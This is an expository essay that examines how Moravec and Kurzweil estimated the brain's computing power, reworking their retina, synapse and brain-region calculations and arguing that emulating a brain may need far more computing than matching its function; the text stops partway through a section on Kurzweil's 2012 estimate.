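# Why emulating a human brain might take far more computing than Moravec and Kurzweil estimated

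## What is being counted when a brain is compared with a computer

To estimate the human brain's computing power is to estimate how fast a computer would have to run to do what a brain does. Writers have offered such figures since at least the 1950s, often to forecast when machines might equal human intelligence. The two best known come from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated about 10^14 (a hundred trillion) instructions per second, and the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who estimated about 10^16 calculations per second, a hundred times more.

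Other figures are far higher. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) lists two estimates of 10^21 calculations per second. The philosopher Paul Thagard reached one by counting proteins, and the physicist Jack Tuszynski based the other on microtubules, the hollow protein tubes in a cell's internal skeleton. Carlsmith also takes two figures from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), 10^27 for tracking the brain's protein complexes and 10^43 for tracking single molecules. AI Impacts, in *Brain performance in FLOPS*, another collection of published estimates, gives a range from 10^12 to 10^28 and warns that some of the estimates do not look credible even on the surface.

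Miscounted neurons cannot explain a spread like that. For the most part these authors were estimating different things.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

Neurons are the brain's main signalling cells. A typical neuron has a cell body, branches called dendrites that mostly receive signals, and one long fibre called the axon that carries signals away. The axon splits at its far end, and each tip meets another cell at a synapse, usually on one of that cell's dendrites.

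Signals are electrical within a neuron and chemical between neurons. Pumps in the neuron's membrane keep different concentrations of charged atoms inside and outside, which produces a voltage across the membrane. The membrane also contains ion channels, proteins that open to let particular charged atoms through. When the voltage reaches a threshold, one set of channels opens and the voltage jumps for about a thousandth of a second. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon to the synapses, where it can release a chemical that crosses a thin gap and opens channels on the receiving neuron, which moves that neuron's voltage slightly up or down. Modellers represent the size of this effect with one number, the synaptic weight, which changes as the brain learns. The arrival of one spike at one synapse is a synaptic event, and most simple estimates of the brain's computing power count these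 events. Carlsmith lists six kinds of signalling that this account leaves out, including chemicals that spread widely through the tissue and signals from glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells.

The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons, a figure that Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) repeats. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced this figure to four brains, all from men aged 50 to 71, and calculated that four brains can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. A second study, of five elderly women, gave 61 to 73 billion. The uncertainty hardly matters for a comparison with computers, because 99 billion is less than twice 61 billion.

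Synapses are harder to count. Most estimates fall between 10^14 and 10^15, or roughly 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the most precise count available is for the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, which has 164 trillion synapses, give or take 17%. The neocortex has most of the cortex's 16 billion neurons, but this count excludes the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which has about 69 billion.

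The average firing rate is the least certain of the basic numbers. Some neurons can fire more than a hundred times a second, and several older estimates used a hundred as the average, but the brain uses too little energy to sustain that rate. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Lennie's own estimate for the cortex was 0.16. An energy calculation in *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception* (2025) gives an average of about one spike per second per neuron across the whole brain. Direct recordings give somewhat higher rates, and Zanichelli and colleagues report 0.5 to 4 per second for human cortex and hippocampus at baseline. But electrodes tend to pick up the more active neurons, so recordings probably overstate the average.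 Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which implies between 10^13 and 10^15 synaptic events per second.

The usual figure for the brain's power use is about 20 watts. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* (2013) gives 15 watts, and the 2025 energy calculation used 10. The brain still accounts for 20 to 25% of the body's energy use, according to the Stanford review.

### Instructions, calculations and FLOP/s

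Moravec counted instructions, the single steps of a computer program. His examples in *Rise of the Robots* are adding two 10-digit numbers and storing the result in a specified place in memory. The customary unit was the MIPS, a million instructions per second, so 10^14 instructions per second is 100 million MIPS. Kurzweil's "calculations per second" does not correspond to any particular machine operation. The usual unit today is the FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point number is a string of digits with an exponent, as in scientific notation, and one operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two of them.

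These units convert only roughly, because an instruction that moves a number into memory does no arithmetic, while one instruction on a modern processor can carry out many floating-point operations at once. A chip will also usually do more operations per second on 16-bit or 8-bit numbers than on standard 32-bit floating-point numbers. Carlsmith, after reviewing evidence that the strength of a synapse carries only a few bits of information, guessed that 8 bits would be enough to model it. It is reasonable to treat 10^14 instructions per second and 10^14 FLOP/s as about the same, allowing an order of magnitude or so for the difference, because the dispute is about factors of a thousand to a trillion.

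A deeper complaint is that none of these units suits a brain. In *Brain limits* (1989), the computer scientist Ralph Merkle found neither the MIPS nor the megaflop (a million floating-point operations) appropriate, and proposed counting synapse operations or the total distance that nerve impulses travel each second. The complaint is fair as a description of brains, but it weakens the estimates less than it might seem to. Carlsmith points out that the estimates require only that a computer performing enough floating-point operations could carry out the brain's tasks, even if the brain does nothing resembling those operations.

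By convention, any such rate is for a simulation that keeps pace with the brain; one that may run ten times slower needs a tenth of the rate. The rate also covers only the computing needed to run the right software, not to find it. In modern AI, finding it can take far more computing than running it. Carlsmith's example is an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 operations to classify one picture and took about 10^19 to train.

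### Memory and the movement of data

A computer that does arithmetic more than fast enough for a model of a brain can still be unable to run it, because the computer must also store the model's state and move data between its own parts in time. Moravec saw this, and a chart in *Power and Presence* (Moravec 1998) rates animals and machines on separate scales for speed and memory.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a fairly simple model of the whole mouse brain needs about 10^14 FLOP/s and one to two terabytes of memory. A single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra, a leading AI chip of 2025, is fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so it would take four to seven of these chips to hold the model. Sending spikes between neurons on different chips would then add a further computing burden.

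This imbalance has grown over time. The same authors report that the peak arithmetic speed of hardware has risen about threefold every two years, while the rate at which chips can read memory has risen 1.6-fold and the rate at which they can exchange data has risen 1.4-fold. They conclude that memory capacity and the links between chips, not arithmetic, are now the main hardware obstacles to simulating mammalian brains.

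One response is to measure the movement of data directly. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* uses a supercomputer benchmark that counts how many links in a network a machine can follow per second, and estimates the brain's rate at 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 links per second. Most of the literature still uses operations per second. Carlsmith also does so, explicitly assuming that memory and communication are adequate, and therefore warns that a FLOP/s figure alone can't show which actual computers would suffice.

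### Doing the job and copying the mechanism

Suppose the units were perfect. There would still be two different questions to ask. One is how much computing it takes to perform the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, by whatever method; a machine that manages this is a functional match. The other is how much it takes to reproduce the brain's own internal processes, closely enough that the model behaves as that brain would and for the same reasons. That is an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom draw nearly the same line: an emulation mimics a system's "internal causal dynamics", while what they call a simulation mimics only its outward results. (Many writers use "simulation" more loosely, for any computer model of neural tissue.)

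Simulating a device's parts can take far more computing than reproducing its output. A laptop can add two eight-digit numbers with one arithmetic operation. It could also get the sum by simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor. To use round numbers for illustration, if the calculator has 5,000 transistors and takes a tenth of a second to add the numbers, and the simulation updates every voltage once a microsecond using 20 operations per transistor, the laptop needs 10^10 operations, ten billion times as many, to get the same sum.

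A middle course is to copy the calculator's stored program and the contents of its memory but ignore the voltages, as emulators of old computers do. Sandberg and Bostrom remark that simulating the electronics would be inefficient and would add little to the functions anyone cares about. Copying only the program and memory is still emulation, but at a coarser level of detail, where "level of detail" means the smallest parts that the model represents. The amount of computing needed to emulate a calculator or a brain therefore depends on the level of detail chosen.

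Choosing the level is easy for the calculator because its engineers designed it so that only the on or off state of each transistor matters. Sandberg and Bostrom mention analogue video effects as a harder case, because getting the output right may require a detailed simulation of the circuit. Much of the critics' dispute with Moravec and Kurzweil is over whether brains are more like the calculator or the video effect, and studying brain tissue more closely may not settle it. Carlsmith describes a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s. Although they could observe and alter any part of it, they found interesting patterns but no meaningful description of how the chip processes information.

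Which question matters depends on what the machine is for. A machine that writes software or designs bridges needs only a functional match, and it need not resemble any particular person. Preserving a particular mind requires more. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a language model trained on one person's diary. It could imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

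### Why a simulation gives only an upper bound

A simulation that reproduces what a system does uses enough computing to do that system's job. The computing needed to simulate a system is therefore an upper bound on the computing needed to do its job, but not a lower bound, as the calculator example shows.

Carlsmith uses a bridge as an example. Someone who wants to cross a river and knows of one brick bridge can count its bricks. If there are 100,000, then 100,000 bricks are enough, but fewer might also be enough. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, suspected that the gap between what the brain uses and the minimum needed may be small for some tasks, because among all the things a brain can do, there are probably some that it does at close to the greatest possible efficiency using most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate the idea. If it is right, estimates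 based on how the brain works would be much more direct evidence of the minimum.

A high estimate of the computing needed to emulate a brain does not by itself refute a low estimate of the computing needed to do what a brain does. Tracking every protein complex may well take 10^27 FLOP/s, but 10^14 could still be enough to do everything a person does. To refute the lower number, a critic has to show that no method could work with so little computing, which is much harder than showing that one particular method needs more. Likewise, a machine that matched human performance at 10^14 FLOP/s would not show how much computing it takes to copy a brain.

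Moravec was fairly clear that the 10^14 estimate is for a functional match. Moravec described it as the power needed for "matching overall human behavior", and the 1998 chart rates each creature by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic its behaviour. Kurzweil was less consistent. Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005) quotes Kurzweil as saying that 10^16 calculations per second would provide "a functional equivalent to all the regions of the brain". In an interview with Computerworld, Kurzweil calls the same number "sufficient to emulate all the regions of the brain" and expects very accurate, detailed simulations of those regions by the late 2020s. A critic who uses "emulate" in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense has a fair complaint against the second statement, but much less of one against the first.

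## Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec reached 10^14 instructions per second by working out how much computing it takes to do the job of the retina, the thin sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, and scaling up to the size of the brain. Neuroscientists understood the retina unusually well, and computers could already do its job. Moravec, who built seeing robots at Carnegie Mellon University, knew how much computing similar operations took in a robot-vision program.

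Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, a book chapter, and again in a journal paper, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), starts from the optic nerve. It has about a million fibres, each the axon of one ganglion cell, the retina's output neuron. Each fibre reports on one small patch of the image and signals a difference in light across space (an edge) or over time (a motion). The retina seems to process about ten of these million-point images a second. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions to make one such detection from a comparable video image. For the retina that gives

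10^6 patches × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by that ratio and concluded that matching the whole brain would take 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

Moravec published several versions of the estimate with slightly different inputs. One, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Early retirement*, compares the brain's weight with that of the retina's image-processing circuitry alone. Moravec put the circuitry at 0.02 grams, so the brain is 75,000 times heavier. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec 2000), he uses "a few hundred" instructions instead of 100 and puts the retina at "over 1,000 MIPS", but still estimates almost 100 million MIPS for the brain. He calls the step from retina to brain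 "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges", a warning he repeated in a computing journal in *Robots, After All* (Moravec 2003).

### Earlier figures and two checks

Moravec based his first estimate on how often neurons can switch, not on the retina's measured function. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec 1976) treated each neuron as a switch that can change state a thousand times a second. For 40 billion neurons, that makes 4 × 10^13 changes a second, which Moravec judged to be about a million times the capacity of a PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories at the time. A PDP-10 ran at just under 1 MIPS, so a million of them come to about 10^12 instructions per second. Moravec later gave this figure for the method in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), a short history of his forecasts. The method is weak because neurons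 fire about once a second on average, not a thousand times, and because the calculation doesn't show how many instructions a switching event equals. Moravec later dismissed counting switching events because the way the parts are connected makes a huge difference to how much useful computation each event yields.

By the mid-1980s Moravec had turned to the retina, which he estimated at 10^9 operations per second. He scaled this up by neuron count and got 10^13 for the brain. For the 1998 version he kept the retina figure but scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14.

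Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers spend about 16,000 instructions on each position, so Deep Blue matched an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, though only at chess. That is a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was only one thirtieth efficient at chess, and concluded that the near-equal match "supports that retina-based extrapolation".

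Deep Blue's match against Kasparov does little to support Moravec's estimate, because nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain applied its computing power to chess. If Moravec had estimated the brain at 10^13 instructions per second, the match would have implied an efficiency of about a third. If he had estimated 10^16, it would have implied about one part in 3,000. Neither is obviously absurd for a brain that evolved to do other things. Deep Blue's speed also reflects its method of searching as many positions as possible. Chess programs that run on phones now beat any human while using less computing than Deep Blue did.

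Moravec's other check uses the brain's memory. If each of its 100 trillion synapses stores about one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have long had roughly one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed, and at that ratio the brain's speed would again be about 100 million MIPS. But Moravec attributes the ratio to customers, who find a machine with much less memory too limited and one with much more too slow. Brains need not have the same ratio, and he lists computers that don't, such as the controllers of high-performance aircraft.

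### Are 100 instructions enough?

Moravec's instruction count is probably about right for the simple operation he had in mind. His 1976 essay gives an independent figure for a carefully hand-coded filter that subtracts the local average from each point of a million-point picture. The filter took a PDP-10 at least 160 seconds, which at just under 1 MIPS is roughly 150 instructions per point. Merkle's *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), the article that proposed counting synapse operations, makes a similar estimate, with advice from the vision researcher Tom Binford. It assumes that a typical ganglion cell compares the light at the centre of its patch with the light around it, and that this takes about 100 additions.

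Merkle assumed that the operation has to run 100 times a second instead of Moravec's ten, so he estimated that the retina needs 10^10 additions per second. Moravec himself gave a reason to doubt the lower rate when he mentioned in his 1976 essay that "special operators" in the eye detect faster flicker. The faster rate alone would raise the brain figure to 10^15.

### What the retina computes

The larger uncertainty comes from the retina's other functions, since neuroscientists now know that it does much more than detect edges and motion. Meister (2025), in *The Standard Model of the Retina*, reports about 40 types of ganglion cell, each the output of its own circuit, and between 100 and 140 types of neuron in all. In the mouse, for example, one network of motion-sensitive cells registers the leading edge of a moving object at nearly the same place whatever the object's speed (Trenholm and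 colleagues 2013, cited in Carlsmith's review for Open Philanthropy).

Having more types of ganglion cell does not by itself require more computing, because the optic nerve still has only about a million fibres and Moravec allowed each one ten detections a second, whatever was being detected. The total depends on how much computation it takes to produce each fibre's signal. Meister's review makes it possible to estimate this, because he finds that a single set of equations, with different parameters for different cell types, explains a wide range of what ganglion cells do.

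The equations describe two stages. Light-sensitive cells pass their signals to bipolar cells, the retina's middle layer. Each bipolar cell takes a weighted sum of the light in its neighbourhood over the recent past. Its synapse then passes the result on through a nonlinear step, typically one that transmits positive values and blocks negative ones. The ganglion cell adds up the outputs of many bipolar cells, each with its own weight:

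G = Σ w_i N(B_i)

Here B_i is the weighted sum in bipolar cell i, N is the nonlinear step, w_i is the weight and G is the ganglion cell's response. Meister points out that N allows the circuit, given enough bipolar cells, to compute in principle any desired function of space and time. The circuit would otherwise reduce to a single weighted average of the light and could do little more than blur or sharpen. Where necessary, modellers add a second sum of the same form for amacrine cells, which mostly inhibit their neighbours.

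For a rough estimate, suppose that the retina has 10 million bipolar cells and that each one takes a weighted sum of 100 points of the image, then of 30 moments of the recent past. Suppose also that the model updates every 10 milliseconds, a time step that Carlsmith notes Maheswaranathan and colleagues used in 2019. Each update of a bipolar cell then takes 130 multiplications and 130 additions, so the bipolar cells together need 2.6 × 10^11 operations per second. If each of the million ganglion cells takes a weighted sum of 100 bipolar signals, that adds another 2 × 10^10. The total is about 3 × 10^11, or 300 times Moravec's figure for the retina. A factor of ten comes from faster updating and a factor of about 30 from the extra work behind each output. With Moravec's multiplier of 100,000, the brain would need 3 × 10^16 operations per second.

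Even this model leaves things out. According to *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025), a two-stage model often works for still images flashed on the retina, but moving natural scenes seem to need at least three layers, and deep neural networks now predict the retina's responses best. Such networks can take a lot of computing. If the first layer applies eight kinds of filter at every point of a million-point image, and each filter covers 15 by 15 points and the last 40 time steps, that layer alone takes 144,000 operations per point, or about 1.4 × 10^13 per second at 100 updates a second. Scaling this up as Moravec did would put the whole brain above 10^18 operations per second.

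These calculations give an amount of computing that would be enough, which may be more than the minimum. Researchers choose such networks to fit recordings from ganglion cells without trying to save arithmetic, and a good programmer could remove much of the repetition, for instance by blurring the image once and using the result for many cells. A machine could also see as well as a person without reproducing the firing of every ganglion cell. Still, Moravec's 100 instructions are for an edge detector, and a program that could replace a living retina would have to do more. His estimate of 10^9 instructions per second is probably 10 to 100 times too low for that.

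### Scaling by neurons, synapses or volume

The multiplier is at least as uncertain. In his 2000 essay *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec states the assumption behind it, which is that although most of the brain is still mysterious, its neurons seem to do about as much work as those of the visual system. Even if that is right, it is unclear whether the multiplier should be based on the number of neurons, the number of synapses or volume.

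The retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain about 86 billion, or roughly 1,000 times as many. Scaling by neuron count therefore lowers Moravec's total to 10^12. Merkle also scaled by neuron count, but his sources at the time put the brain anywhere between 10^10 and 10^12 neurons, 100 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, so his estimate ranged from 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second. Today's neuron count would narrow Merkle's range to about 10^13. He also multiplied 10^15 synapses by ten impulses a second and got 10^16 synapse operations per second, a hundred times the top of his retina range. He did not find the gap surprising, because an addition performed by a whole circuit is a more powerful step than one synapse operation.

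Hanson and other readers (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pressed Moravec on several points, and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg raised this one. Sandberg thought volume a poor guide because the two tissues differ so much in structure, and calculated that the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. (He concluded that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude "too small", but his arithmetic makes it too large.)

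Moravec answered that one big neuron takes the same materials and energy as two half its size, so evolution should maximise computation per unit of volume, not per neuron. He suggested that one neuron with 10,000 synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. The argument has some merit, and it implies that synapses matter. If the retina's 100 million neurons average 50 synapses each, the retina has 5 billion synapses, and the brain, with 10^14 to 10^15, has 20,000 to 200,000 times as many.

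The table applies each multiplier to Moravec's figure for the retina and to the higher figure calculated above from Meister's equations. All totals are in operations per second.

| Scaled by | Brain relative to retina | Retina at 10^9 | Retina at 3 × 10^11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000 | 10^12 | 3 × 10^14 |
| Synapses | 20,000 to 200,000 | 2 × 10^13 to 2 × 10^14 | 6 × 10^15 to 6 × 10^16 |
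| Weight | 75,000 | 7.5 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^16 |
| Volume | 100,000 | 10^14 | 3 × 10^16 |

The multipliers based on synapse count and volume roughly agree, which gives some support to Moravec's choice. However, his figure of 50 synapses per neuron is only an illustration. If the true average is 10, the synapse multipliers are five times higher.

The retina is unusual tissue, and no multiplier can correct for that. Sandberg called it highly optimised and stereotyped, and added that it has to be flat, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more. Moravec agreed that the retina is not typical but thought the error could go either way. The retina has to be thin and transparent, and vision is so important that evolution may have packed more computation into it than into average tissue, which would make his estimate of 10^14 too high. Alternatively, evolution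 may have found better designs in tissue free from those constraints, which would make the estimate too low.

The Foresight Institute post cuts the estimate to between 10^13 and 10^14, on the grounds that the retina is probably highly optimised, does not learn, and does not consist mainly of bundles of wiring as the brain does. The difference in wiring does support a lower figure, but the difference in learning supports a higher one, if anything, because the brain also has to change its synapses as it works.

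### Stevens's 500 equations

John Stevens's estimate for the retina, published in *Byte* magazine in April 1985, is much higher than Moravec's. Hernandez's online discussion *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, which took its title from Moravec's paper, quotes the passage. According to Stevens, fully simulating 10 milliseconds of one retinal nerve cell's processing means solving about 500 simultaneous nonlinear differential equations 100 times. He estimated that this would take a Cray supercomputer at least several minutes, and that simulating 10 milliseconds of activity in the whole retina, with its 10 million or more such cells, would take at least 100 years.

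Solving 500 equations 100 times per 10 milliseconds comes to 5 million solutions a second for one cell, or 5 × 10^13 a second for 10 million cells. Moravec allowed 10^9 instructions a second for the whole retina, so even if each solution took only one instruction, Stevens's figure would be 50,000 times higher.

In practice a solution takes far more than one instruction. A Cray of that period could do very roughly 10^8 operations a second, so five minutes of its time is about 3 × 10^10 operations, or 600,000 per solution. A program would need about that many if it solved all 500 equations together by a general method, as though every part of the cell directly affected every other part. In a real neuron each piece of membrane exchanges current only with the pieces next to it, and a program that exploits this needs far fewer operations. The 50,000 is therefore a firm minimum for Stevens's level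 of detail, but his Cray times depend more on the method of solution than on the retina.

Stevens and Moravec can both be right, because Stevens estimated the computing needed for an emulation, while Moravec estimated how much it would take to reproduce only the function. The 500 equations presumably track the electrical state of each part of one cell, whereas Moravec wanted only the output, the detected edges and motions. Divided among 100 billion neurons, his estimate allows 1,000 instructions per second for each, which he called "probably not enough to simulate an actual neuron". He had in mind very efficient programs that imitate the combined function of assemblies of about a thousand neurons.

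Meister's review helps assess how much of Stevens's detail matters to the output. The basic model treats each bipolar and amacrine cell as a single unit with one output, and it still predicts a wide range of ganglion cell responses. But in the starburst amacrine cell, which helps detect the direction of motion, each segment of the branching dendrites seems to do its own computation, and individual terminals of a bipolar cell may do so too. Meister represents each segment or terminal as another unit of the same simple kind. This multiplies the number of units but does not require simulating the cell's membrane.

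### Does the complexity of neurons matter?

Critics often object that Moravec underestimated neurons. In the peer commentary, Paul Hughes complained that Moravec had ignored the microtubules inside each cell and treated neurons as simple switches. Moravec replied that his comparison "doesn't start with neurons but with the whole retina as a functional unit". Anything useful that happens inside retinal cells must affect what the retina does, so if 1,000 MIPS can do the same, that figure already covers every mechanism that matters. The exception, he added, would be if the retina produces results that no one yet suspects.

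This is a sound answer about the retina. Discovering another thousand interacting proteins in a bipolar cell would not show that replacing the retina takes more computing, just as examining a calculator's transistors more closely does not make addition harder. But the answer holds only if Moravec's programs matched everything the retina does. The 40 types of ganglion cell suggest that his edge and motion detectors matched only part of it, and the retina did turn out to produce results that his programs did not.

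The reply is weaker for the rest of the brain. If the cortex's large neurons do more useful computation per cubic millimetre than the retina's small ones, perhaps because their long dendrites process signals in ways that retinal cells do not, a figure calibrated on the retina would not account for their complexity and would be too low. Ruling this out would require repeating the exercise on a piece of cortex by fully describing what it does, writing an efficient program that does the same, and counting the instructions. Meister considers the retina's standard model unique in systems neuroscience, so for most of the brain even the first step is missing. Moravec told Sandberg that he would use another structure if he had "convincing computational analogs" for one.

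The reply does not work for emulation, because Moravec's method allows a programmer to replace a thousand neurons with anything that gives the same useful output.

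## Kurzweil's estimates from synapses and brain regions

Moravec started from the work of one organ, but Kurzweil's early estimate simply counts the brain's connections. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, multiplied three round numbers:

10^11 neurons × 1,000 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second per connection = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

Kurzweil reasoned that most of the brain's calculating happens at the connections between neurons, which are slow but all work at once. In *The Singularity*, an interview from about the same time, he spoke of "a hundred trillion things going on at the same time". He considered the inputs to his estimate "conservatively high".

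In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil instead extrapolated from computer models of particular brain regions. He got 10^14 to 10^15 and adopted 10^16 to be cautious. This differs from his 2001 figure by only a factor of two, but the 2001 figure comes from counting events at synapses, while the 2005 figure is a rounded-up estimate of the computing needed to match the brain's function. The book also gives an estimate of 10^19 for copying a particular person's brain.

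### Varying the three factors

The weakest number in the 2001 product is the 200. Kurzweil's 2005 book gives a connection a "reset time" of five milliseconds, which means it can act at most 200 times a second. Using 200 in the product therefore assumes that every connection in the brain always acts at that maximum rate. But the brain's energy supply can't support an average of even two spikes per second per neuron. At an average of one spike per second, the product falls to 10^14. Kurzweil (2024) still uses a high rate in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, putting human neural processing at "several hundred cycles per second".

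One defense of the 200 is that a simple simulation may update every connection at every fixed time step, whether or not a spike has arrived. With five-millisecond steps, that is 200 updates a second for each connection, which makes Kurzweil's product about right. But a program can skip inactive connections, so the 200 reflects one way of writing the software rather than something the brain requires.

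The other factors are more likely to be too low, except for the neuron count, which is only about 16% above the usual 86 billion. A thousand connections per neuron gives 10^14 in total, fewer than the 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex alone, and the true total could be close to 10^15. Kurzweil also allowed just one calculation per event. That is close to the minimum, because in the simplest point neuron models, a spike's arrival does little more than add the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. A model needs more calculations if the synapse's strength also changes with recent use, or if nearby synapses affect one another. Ten to 1,000 operations per event is a reasonable range to try.

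| Assumptions | Connections | Events per connection per second | Calculations per event | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's 2001 product | 10^14 | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10^16 |
| Lower firing rate | 10^14 | 1 | 1 | 10^14 |
| Lower rate, more synapses | 10^15 | 1 | 1 | 10^15 |
| Same, with 10 calculations per event | 10^15 | 1 | 10 | 10^16 |
| Same, with 1,000 calculations per event | 10^15 | 1 | 1,000 | 10^18 |

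Kurzweil's errors therefore tend to cancel. His firing rate is about 200 times too high, his synapse count may be ten times too low, and if each event takes 20 calculations, the total comes back to 2 × 10^16. The same thing happens on a smaller scale in *Brain limits*, where Merkle multiplied ten times as many synapses as Kurzweil by a twentieth of the rate, and so got half the total. The two results don't confirm each other, because Merkle's ten impulses a second is also more than the brain can sustain. Carlsmith's modern version of the calculation uses the lower firing rate.

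The last factor, the number of calculations per event, is the hardest to correct. Neuroscientists can measure firing rates and count synapses, but the number of calculations depends on how much of what happens at a synapse the model has to include. In 2001, Kurzweil had a very simple step in mind. His projections of future hardware assumed "neural net connection calculations", which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper than the calculations of an ordinary processor of the time.

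The product of connections and rate can also be read as the number of messages passed between neurons. Passing messages may be harder to scale up than addition. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* points out that as a computer gets larger, the number of links it needs grows faster than the number of processors.

### Scaling up from models of regions

*The Singularity Is Near* scales up three regional models. One is Moravec's retina, which Kurzweil scales by weight to get 10^14.

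Another estimate comes from Lloyd Watts, the founder of Audience, a company that used models of human hearing to process sound. Part of Watts's software measures the difference between when a sound reaches each of two sensors, as the brain does with two ears to locate the sound. Watts estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10^11 calculations per second. According to Kurzweil, the regions of auditory cortex responsible for this have at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons. Multiplying by 1,000 gives 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

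The third model is a University of Texas simulation of a patch of the cerebellum with 10^4 neurons. It needed about 10^8 calculations per second, or 10^4 for each neuron. At that rate, 10^11 neurons would need about 10^15 calculations per second.

(Kurzweil disclosed that he was an adviser to Audience and an investor in Moravec's robotics company.)

Kurzweil argued that his approach is corroborated by the similar answers that different ways of making the estimate give. The agreement is less impressive when all three models are scaled in the same way. The table uses Kurzweil's figure of 10^11 neurons for the brain and 10^8 for the retina.

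| Region | Calculations per second for the model | Neurons in the region | Calculations per neuron per second | Kurzweil's total for the brain | Total if scaled by neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 10^9 | 10^8 | 10 | 10^14 | 10^12 |
| Auditory cortex | 10^11 | 10^8 | 1,000 | 10^14 | 10^14 |
| Cerebellum | 10^8 | 10^4 | 10,000 | 10^15 | 10^15 |

The computing required per neuron varies a thousandfold across the three regions. Kurzweil's totals fall within a factor of ten of each other only because he scaled the retina by weight and the other two regions by neuron count. Moravec argued against scaling the retina by neuron count because its neurons are unusually small. He may have been right, but if so, neuron count is a doubtful guide for the other two regions as well.

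Moravec's and Watts's programs do a job that the brain does, using whatever method their programmers found convenient. The Texas simulation is closer to an emulation, though a simple one, because it represents individual neurons. It makes sense that it needs the most computing per neuron.

It's hard to put much weight on the hearing estimate because it has errors in both directions. If the regions responsible have more than 0.1% of the brain's neurons, as Kurzweil's "at least" allows, the multiplier and the total should be smaller. On the other hand, those regions do much more than locate sounds, and Watts's 10^11 covers only that job. The brain also first compares arrival times in the brainstem, before the signals reach the cortex. If most of the work happens there, in far fewer neurons, the multiplier should be much larger.

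The cerebellum is a better starting point in one respect, because it contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, and for those Kurzweil is extrapolating from a small piece of tissue to more of the same. But most of them are granule cells with a handful of inputs each, while a neuron in the neocortex has around 10,000 synapses, so an estimate of computing per neuron based on the cerebellum is probably too low for the cortex. If a cortical neuron needs 100 times as much computing as one in the Texas simulation, the cortex's 16 billion neurons need 1.6 × 10^16 calculations per second. That is roughly Kurzweil's cautious estimate of 10^16 and 16 times his estimate of 10^15.

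Kurzweil reported that the auditory simulation gave results similar to people's in hearing tests, and that the cerebellum simulation did similarly well in tests of skill formation. He acknowledged that the hearing tests did not prove the auditory model perfect. These results are still a reason to take the models seriously, but only for the functions that the researchers tested.

Kurzweil argues more generally that reproducing what an organ does is simpler than simulating its cells. His example in the 2005 book is the artificial pancreas, a device that measures glucose and releases insulin without simulating pancreatic cells. In *How Neuronanotechnology Will Lead to Melding of Mind and Machine*, Kurzweil (2007) makes the stronger claim that models of whole brain regions turn out simpler than models of single neurons. He raised the objection that a pancreas is "just a glob of cells" while the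 brain has intricate circuitry, but answered only that the same principles apply. That answer is incomplete, because insulin-producing cells all release the same hormone, so a device needs to get only the total right. Two neighbouring neurons may carry different information, which a model that kept only their total would lose.

The cerebellum is a better example for Kurzweil. His 2024 book describes how it helps a person catch a fly ball. It keeps the hand and the ball in the relative positions familiar from earlier catches, and speeds up the hand if it lags. This is easier than solving the equations for the ball's flight and the body's movements, and a program could do the same without simulating any neurons. None of Kurzweil's three regional models tests whether similar shortcuts exist for reasoning or language.

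### The 2012 estimate and the dispute over the genome

Kurzweil made a new estimate for his 2012 book, *How to Create a Mind*. In a self-interview on the book's *About The Author* page, he says that the result was "again" 10^14. He also gives the 2005 result as about 10^14, with a range up to 10^16 "to be conservative". By this later account, his best estimate is the same as Moravec's, and the better-known 10^16 includes a 100-fold safety margin.

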